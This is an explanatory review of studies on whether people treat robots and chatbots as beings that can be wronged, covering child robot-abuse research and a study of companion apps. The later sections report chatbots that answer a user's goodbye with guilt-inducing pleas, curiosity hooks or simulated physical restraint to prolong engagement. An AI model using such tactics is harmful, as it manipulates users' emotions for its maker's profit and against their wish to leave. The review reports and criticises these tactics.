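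Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Ray could have feelings such as happiness, which is a separate question from whether Ray has a mind. The average was about 3.2, below the midpoint. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about three in ten people rated Ray above the midpoint. The share of people who see a robot as a possible victim could therefore be well below 42% or slightly above it, depending on the question and on whether they have just met the robot. None of these surveys asked people about a robot that had protested against their own order. Such a protest might raise the share further.

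Koban and Banks found that people who thought Ray could feel were more likely to say it had a mind. Each extra point on the seven-point feeling scale went with 1.76 times the odds of saying yes, which would raise a 50% chance to 64%. The link was weaker for abilities such as moving and perceiving (1.40). They found no significant link for social and moral abilities, such as telling right from wrong. However, participants answered all the questions after seeing the robot, so some may have decided first that Ray had a mind and then credited it with feelings for that reason.

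### Believing in feelings and still expecting obedience

People may not protect a machine even if they believe it can feel. In Sentience Institute's 2026 survey, 64% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, down from 75% in 2021. Support for welfare standards to protect sentient AIs fell from 59% to 51%.

In the same survey, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans, and one respondent described AI as "something that is not human to be controlled by humans". Since 64% favoured respect, at least 49% must have favoured both respect and subservience. This fits the role account, in which people can respect a robot and still expect it to do as they say.

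Dreksler and colleagues similarly found that people were readier to give AI systems with subjective experience the duties of a moral agent than the protections of a moral patient. Strong majorities thought such systems should treat others well and be accountable for their actions. But both the public and the researchers surveyed were divided on whether to protect such systems' welfare for their own sake. Support for protecting them was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

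### Concern for things that feel nothing

The survey by Ladak and colleagues offers some support for the patiency hypothesis, because perceived experience predicted moral patiency more strongly for AI systems than for other entities. Across all 26 entities, ten extra points for experience went with about 5.2 extra points for moral patiency for AI systems and 4.3 for the others. Ladak and colleagues suggest that experience may matter especially for AI because people think AI lacks it.

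But people also expressed some concern for machines they thought had no mind. In the analysis of AI systems alone, the predicted moral patiency of a system perceived to have no experience or agency is about 17 out of 100. Perceived experience and agency explained only 18% of the variation in the ratings.

Having a physical body may explain some of the rest. The four systems with the highest moral patiency were the robot puppy, the humanoid Sophia, the four-legged industrial robot Spot and the Tesla self-driving car. People may simply dislike the idea of smashing a complicated object. After a further analysis, Ladak and colleagues concluded that concern for the owner's loss was unlikely to explain their findings.

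A high moral patiency rating may not mean that people think something can suffer. People thought a river could feel almost nothing but rated its moral patiency far above that of any AI. They may value rivers in themselves or because people and animals depend on them.

These surveys may understate concern for AI. Ladak and colleagues and Dreksler and colleagues both recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) adjusted for demographic differences and still found that Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI than a nationally representative sample did.

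### What people count as wronging a robot

Banks asked 442 people in the United States to write short stories about a robot being wronged. Such stories can show what people think would wrong a robot, which a rating of moral patiency does not. Each participant first watched a video in which a robot named Ray introduced itself. Ray had a humanoid body, a six-legged spider-like body or a one-eyed machine body, depending on the video, but always spoke the same words in the same voice.

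The story prompts came from moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong intuitively on several separate grounds, such as care and fairness. Banks used six of these grounds and asked each participant about good or bad treatment on three of them. She grouped the actions in the stories into themes. The table lists the most common theme for each prompt, with the number of mentions.

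| Moral foundation | Most common good treatment | Most common bad treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Care or harm | Being friendly and talking to the robot (126) | Attacking it physically (131) |
| Fairness or unfairness | Treating it like a human (84) | Shutting it out of social life or public places (108) |
| Loyalty or betrayal | Becoming its friend or companion (106) | Exploiting it (73) |
| Authority or subversion | Deferring to it or obeying it (99) | Resisting it, for example by insulting or disabling it (41) |
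| Purity or degradation | Keeping it clean and intact (123) | Damaging or defacing its body (68) |
| Liberty or oppression | Teaching it and helping it reach its goals (97) | Confining it or limiting its experiences (66) |

In some stories, giving an order wrongs the robot. The oppression stories contain 32 mentions of forcing Ray to work or act against its will. In one, Ray has to work "until his internal parts were no longer operational", which is close to the complaint of a robot that refuses to lift a crate that is too heavy. In other stories, it is harmful to tell the robot "You are just a robot", which is almost exactly what the adult told Robovie before shutting it in the closet.

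Banks did not count how many answers appealed to the robot's own interests and how many to its function or its value as property. The two are often hard to separate. Asking Ray's permission before touching it clearly respects its wishes, and selling its parts for scrap clearly treats it as property, but voiding its warranty could fit either category. A warranty normally protects the owner's money, yet one participant presented voiding it as unfair to Ray. Banks compares this to violating a person's right to healthcare.

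The stories cannot show how many people believe that a robot can be wronged, because the prompts were written on the premise that it can. In one, Banks asked what it would look like to treat Ray with disregard for its "physical, mental or emotional well-being". Banks also excluded answers that rejected a prompt's premise altogether. Participants could write about Ray's suffering as they would about a fictional character's, without thinking that real robots suffer.

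### Condemning the abuser without seeing a victim

In the study of robot abuse videos, Yang and colleagues asked viewers whether the treatment they saw was morally acceptable and whether robots should have legal protection. Viewers who saw someone tear the legs off a spider-like robot often discussed it as a machine. One said it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Others objected that the destruction was wasteful, or said property law already protected robots. Some felt sorry for the robot but thought their reaction made no sense, including one who "did irrationally feel bad for it".

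Viewers of the two-legged robot talked more about the character of the people who bullied it. Viewers of the third robot also criticised the attackers, and some compared the abuse to torturing an animal or said the robot deserved protection from harm. Another viewer replied that nobody would give a toaster rights just because it looked human.

Yang and colleagues conclude that as robots become more humanlike, people reason less about property and more about the abuser's character. That is plausible, but they do not report how many viewers gave each reason, and the attacks differed between robots. They also describe the third robot inconsistently, calling it fully humanoid when they describe the video but "animal-like" and "four-legged" when they discuss the comments. It was probably a humanoid, since two of the comments mention that it resembled a human.

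The comments about character matter most for the patiency hypothesis. One viewer thought it wrong "to get enjoyment out of harming something that can't harm you back", which can be true even if the robot feels nothing. Someone with this view might heed a robot's begging because they do not want to act like a bully. The "only if" version of the hypothesis rules this out.

Viewers' reported anger also differed from their facial expressions. They reported about as much anger after watching the third robot as after watching the two-legged one, but software that analysed their faces through a webcam detected many more brief expressions of anger at the abuse of the two-legged robot. The software may misread faces, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

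### How judgements change with age

Adults can want someone punished for attacking a robot even when they think the robot was barely hurt. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 415 children and one with 156 adults. In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy named Matt who pushed Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. The adults later answered the same questions. The table gives the adults' average ratings on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

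| Question | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: how much Drew was hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Children: how much Drew can feel | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Adults: how much Drew was hurt | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Adults: how much Drew can feel | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Children thought that the robot was hurt almost as much as the boy, and that Matt deserved about the same punishment for attacking either one. Adults thought the robot was hurt no more than the toy bear. Even so, the punishment they wanted was only 0.37 points lower for attacking the robot than for attacking the boy, compared with 0.93 points lower for attacking the bear.

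Perceived hurt cannot explain why adults treated the robot and the bear differently. They may have thought that a robot costs more than a toy bear, or that pushing a humanoid robot shows worse character than pushing a bear. The second explanation fits the comments about bullying in the study of abuse videos.

Another experiment asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was "okay" to treat Drew this way. Compared with mistreating the boy, older children found mistreating the robot more acceptable than younger children did. They also thought the robot could feel less. Across the boy, robot and bear, children found the mistreatment more acceptable the less they thought Drew could feel. Perceived feeling predicted these judgements better than perceived agency did. This fits the idea that concern depends on perceived feeling, although children may learn both attitudes from adults at about the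 same age.

### What children gave up for a robot

People can tell a researcher that pushing a robot is wrong without giving anything up. In their last experiment, Reinecke and colleagues therefore gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 tokens that they could either share or keep and exchange for a prize. Each child had four tokens to divide with a boy, four with a robot, four with a toy bear and four with a rock.

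Children did not give the robot significantly fewer tokens than the boy, and they gave both more than the rock. Children who thought the recipients had more feeling or more agency gave more, but both links were only just significant (p of about .045 and .03). Beliefs about the robot's mind were therefore somewhat connected to how many tokens children gave up, but children were quite generous even to a robot they thought could feel less than the boy.

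Some of that generosity may have been for show, because the children chose in front of an experimenter. A few even gave tokens to the rock. The youngest may have been playing along, as children do when they feed a doll. Reinecke and colleagues planned to repeat the task with adults but did not, so the study did not test whether adults, who mostly deny that a robot can be hurt, would also give something up for one.

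## Robots and chatbots in everyday use

The children who shared tokens with a robot knew that an experimenter was watching. In a shopping complex in Osaka, some other children punched and kicked a robot when no adult was nearby. Nobody had given them a task or asked them to behave well. People who use companion chatbots at home are in a similar position, though they can also expect to talk to the same chatbot again the next day.

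### A robot that asked children to step aside

The robot in Osaka was a Robovie, the type that an adult shut in a closet in Kahn and colleagues' study. Brščić, Kanda and colleagues operated it remotely as it moved around the complex. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, it politely asked anyone blocking its path to step aside, and if they didn't, it went the other way. Unsupervised groups of children blocked it on purpose, and some went on to hit, kick and shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit it on the head with a bottle.

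In *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) list polite, strong and emotional requests among the approaches to robot abuse that do not seem to work well. They also cite an anecdotal report that another social robot's angry expressions had some success in calming aggressive boys, but that its other emotional expressions tended to make matters worse.

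Brščić and colleagues had more success making the robot run away. They programmed it to estimate the risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for taller people or a busier spot. This reduced the abuse, but the robot had to interrupt its work each time. The method relies on adults to restrain the children, so it does not depend on what the children think the robot is.

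### Children who thought the robot was suffering

Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children, aged 5 to 9, whom they had seen seriously abusing the robot. Seventeen described it as human-like and three as machine-like. IEEE Spectrum reports that half thought their actions were "stressful or painful" for the robot. Most said they did it because they were curious how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it.

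The children in Osaka are the clearest evidence that seeing a robot as something that can be harmed is not enough to make people heed its objection. Participants in the electric shock experiments may have cared about the robot and obeyed the experimenter anyway. Nobody had ordered the children to hit anything, and they could have walked away freely, but about half of them carried on with something they said was unpleasant for the robot.

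The children's answers may be weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers interviewed them after the abuse, so some may not have thought the robot minded until an adult asked. The researchers later wrote more cautiously that about half of the children believed the robot could perceive the abuse. A child could believe that without thinking that the abuse hurt the robot.

The interviews also can't show whether seeing the robot as a moral patient makes abuse less likely, because Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused it. If most of the children who walked past had thought the robot could suffer, that belief might have restrained many of them. To find out, the researchers would have needed to interview those children too.

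Curiosity about the robot's reactions is also a problem for the patiency hypothesis. A robot that seems to mind being hit is more interesting to hit than an object that doesn't react, so seeing the robot as something that can be hurt may be partly why some children hit it. They paid close attention to its objections but didn't treat them as a reason to stop.

Children sometimes take a machine's protest seriously. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Radiolab programme once asked some children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a furry toy robot, upside down. The children held the doll for a long time and quickly let the hamster go. The Furby protested loudly, and the children said they worried that they were hurting it, even though they knew it was only a toy.

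One difference is that those children had an adult with them, while the children in the mall were mostly with other children. In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) divide robot abuse into four stages: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They observed 522 children over 12 hours and found that children were more likely to begin mild or physical abuse when another child was already doing it. They also studied 363 children who had physically abused the robot, and found that these children were more likely to go on to worse abuse if other children joined in or encouraged them.

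These are correlations, and rowdy children may simply arrive together. Still, friends in the mall may have made it easier for children to ignore any concern they felt, as the experimenter did for participants in the shock experiments.

### Getting angry instead of asking

Nishiwaki and colleagues studied the problem in a laboratory, with one child at a time. Twenty-three children aged 7 to 9 took breaks from arithmetic in a room that a Robovie was patrolling. A student showed each child how the robot reacted when someone stood in its way, invited the child to try, and then sat down in a corner. The child could do anything for the rest of the six-minute break.

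Each child met the robot four times. It wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem to be a different robot. One version only repeated calm requests to move. The other three acted angry if the child kept blocking them. The furious version raised its voice, swung its arm and said, "Get out of the way, now!" The quiet version looked down and warned that it was getting angry. The scolding version told the child off, saying that people who are bullied almost always find it unpleasant.

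When left alone, the children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times (p = .011). The quiet and scolding robots made no significant difference, and none of the three kinds of anger significantly reduced the total time children spent in the robot's way.

The scolding robot was the only one that gave a moral reason and drew attention to how a victim feels. If children heed a robot because they think it can suffer, or because it gives a good reason, the scolding should have helped. This is a weak test, though, because Nishiwaki and colleagues deliberately made the wording slightly too difficult for children so that the robot would seem intelligent. With 23 participants, they also could not show that scolding worked less well than fury.

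The researchers suspect that the furious robot worked because it was frightening. A child who moves aside out of fear has complied, but may not have heeded the objection and need not see the robot as a moral patient. The child may instead be worried about harm to someone other than the robot. Not every child expected the robot to hurt anyone, though. One said that "Robots do not hit, but a person might".

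In interviews afterwards, 15 of the 23 children said at least some of the robots had looked troubled, but only four said they had felt sorry for them. Thirteen said they were curious or amused. One child, who wanted to hear what the robot would say next, explained, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity".

### Apps that answer a goodbye with a plea

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. These chatbots have no bodies, so they cannot kneel or sob and nobody can hit them, but they can object when a user leaves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye and whether the reply makes people stay.

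Many people say goodbye to chatbots, even though a program doesn't need it. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. The social-response account describes this sort of habit. An app can also use a goodbye to detect that a user is about to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye to six popular apps and collected 200 replies from each. In each conversation, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list. They call these "real farewells" in their abstract, but no real users took part. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

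The share of replies that used at least one tactic was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never used any. The researchers' average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. Neither average measures how often real users meet a plea, because the researchers weighted every app equally, however many people use it.

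It is also unclear whether anyone designed these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters picked at random. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply there might come from a character whose creator wanted it to behave that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from how companies train the models.

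### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies. Five used tactics from the apps, and the sixth was an ordinary goodbye that wished them a calm and peaceful day. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. As far as they knew, staying longer earned them nothing.

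| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
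| Premature exit | Asks "You're leaving already?" and protests that the two of them have only just met | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |
| None (ordinary goodbye) | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

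Every tactic kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The reply that De Freitas and colleagues label emotional neglect is the closest to the pleas in the robot experiments, because it implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot. Compared with the ordinary goodbye, it kept people about 26 seconds longer, the smallest increase of any tactic. The reply that hinted at something interesting kept them 82 seconds longer, without suggesting that Jessie would suffer.

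Part of the difference may arise because a question or an outburst invites an answer, while "Have a peaceful day" closes the conversation. Someone who answered Jessie's plea with one sentence and then left would stay perhaps half a minute longer. A fairer comparison would include a friendly question that put no pressure on the user.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants then rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie hinted at having one more thing to say. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages and words after any of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry participants wrote a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

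Of the feelings the study measured, guilt is the closest to concern for the chatbot. One of the three guilt questions asked whether participants had felt like apologising to it for trying to end the conversation. If people had stayed because they thought Jessie would suffer, guilt should have shown up, most of all in response to "I need you!" So there is no sign that people stayed because they saw the chatbot as a moral patient. But De Freitas and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought Jessie could be hurt, and people can want to comfort someone without feeling guilty.

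Some of what participants wrote does look like concern. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. Among those who received the plea, 54% answered politely. When Jessie then told one participant that it feared being left alone again, the participant replied, "You have been more than enough", and later, "You take care of yourself too". Another 21% of this group pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

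The participant who reassured Jessie may have believed that it was upset, or may just have been polite. Politeness alone could explain the reassurance, since 44% of the participants Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm were polite too. Across all five manipulative replies, three-quarters of participants answered the objection by repeating that they were leaving. Counting only the extra minutes they spent chatting would make the replies look successful, even though most people did not heed the objection.

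People who have talked to the same companion every night for a year may feel much guiltier about leaving than people who have talked to it for 15 minutes. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that chatting for 15 minutes instead of five made no difference. However, they tested only the hint about one more thing to say, which relies on curiosity. Sympathy probably depends on knowing someone well, but curiosity may not.

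### Who resents a plea

In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed them one goodbye with one of the same replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using the app averaged 70 after the plea, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hint about one more thing to say. People who read the plea were also more willing to criticise the app to others and to hold the company liable. The more manipulative people thought a reply was, the worse their opinion of the app.

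So the plea was among the least effective ways of keeping people on the app and among the most resented. Briggs and Scheutz suggested that sobbing looks like trickery to anyone who thinks a person is controlling the robot. A plea from an app may look like trickery too, because users can see that a company profits when they stay. Some participants in the first experiment compared Jessie on Reddit to clingy friends and controlling former partners, which suggests that people may also dislike being manipulated even when they believe the distress is real.

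### A chatbot that can leave

Since August 2025, some versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude have been able to end a conversation if a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" about whether Claude has any moral status. It presents the feature mainly as a precaution with little downside, in case Claude has welfare that abuse could harm. Claude is supposed to use it only as a last resort, and not when users may be about to harm themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately.

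Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its usage policy would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude from 12 November (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*). The ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. At the time, Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude ends a conversation.

By letting Claude end abusive chats, the company is acting on the possibility that its product is a moral patient. This doesn't show how users see Claude or whether they heed its objections. Like the mall robot's escape, ending the chat stops the abuse whatever the user believes.

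### Distress in someone else's interest

A companion app that begs a user to stay and a robot that sobs over an unethical order both show distress to change what a person does. The app's maker has a financial interest in the result, since most of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues examined make money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, which bring in more when conversations last longer. The exception among the six, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which suggests that a companion can let people go if its maker wants it to.

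Briggs and Scheutz made a Nao robot sob because they were looking for a way to stop people from using robots to do wrong. They assumed the operator would already know that an order would cause harm and to some extent intend it, so explaining the harm would achieve little. They therefore wanted the robot to interact with the operator in a way that made it socially harder to go ahead. They accepted that this would not stop a completely determined operator, and they warned that using displays of emotion to influence people has its own ethical pitfalls.

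In their view, a robot must be able to correctly perceive the situation, correctly judge whether an action is acceptable, and adapt its behaviour to influence the operator in order to bring about an ethical outcome. The distress display provides only the third ability. A manufacturer can build that ability without the other two, producing something like an app that pleads with every user who says goodbye.

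People have no good way to tell whether a robot's distress is real, whereas a supervisor can check its warning about a heavy crate. This is a strong argument for having robots give reasons first. Briggs and Scheutz could reply that reasons won't stop the operator they are worried about, who knows the reasons and doesn't care. But it is far from clear that a robot's distress would stop an operator who is willing to hurt people.

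Nishiwaki and colleagues address the same worry about anger. They suggest that it might be acceptable for a robot to show anger to stop serious abuse, for instance in a school where letting children bully a robot could encourage them to bully each other. They think the robot should make polite requests first, then get angry slowly, only with children who persist and only if parents and teachers have agreed to it. They also take seriously the view that robots should never frighten people and that adults should teach children not to abuse robots.

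Those conditions would rule out most of what the companion apps do. The apps' pleas came after only four exchanges, in response to a reasonable wish to leave. Consent is the most useful condition because people can apply it without deciding whether the robot's cause is good. A school can agree in advance to a robot that gets angry at bullies, and a company's staff can agree to one that protests against unsafe orders, but few people would agree to an app that makes them feel guilty for logging off.

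Even in the mall, the robot's interests and its operator's were hard to separate. A robot that gets angry when children block it may teach them not to bully, but its anger also helps it finish its patrol for its operator. Nishiwaki and colleagues ask who would be responsible if a robot's anger badly frightened a child, but do not answer.

Resentment gives users some protection, but little against the hint about one more thing to say. That hint kept users longest, and people hardly minded it. A company that learns from these results will drop the begging and keep the hints. In the meantime, crude pleas could make people slower to listen when a robot has a good reason to say "please don't", because they have learned from an app that the phrase is a sales technique.
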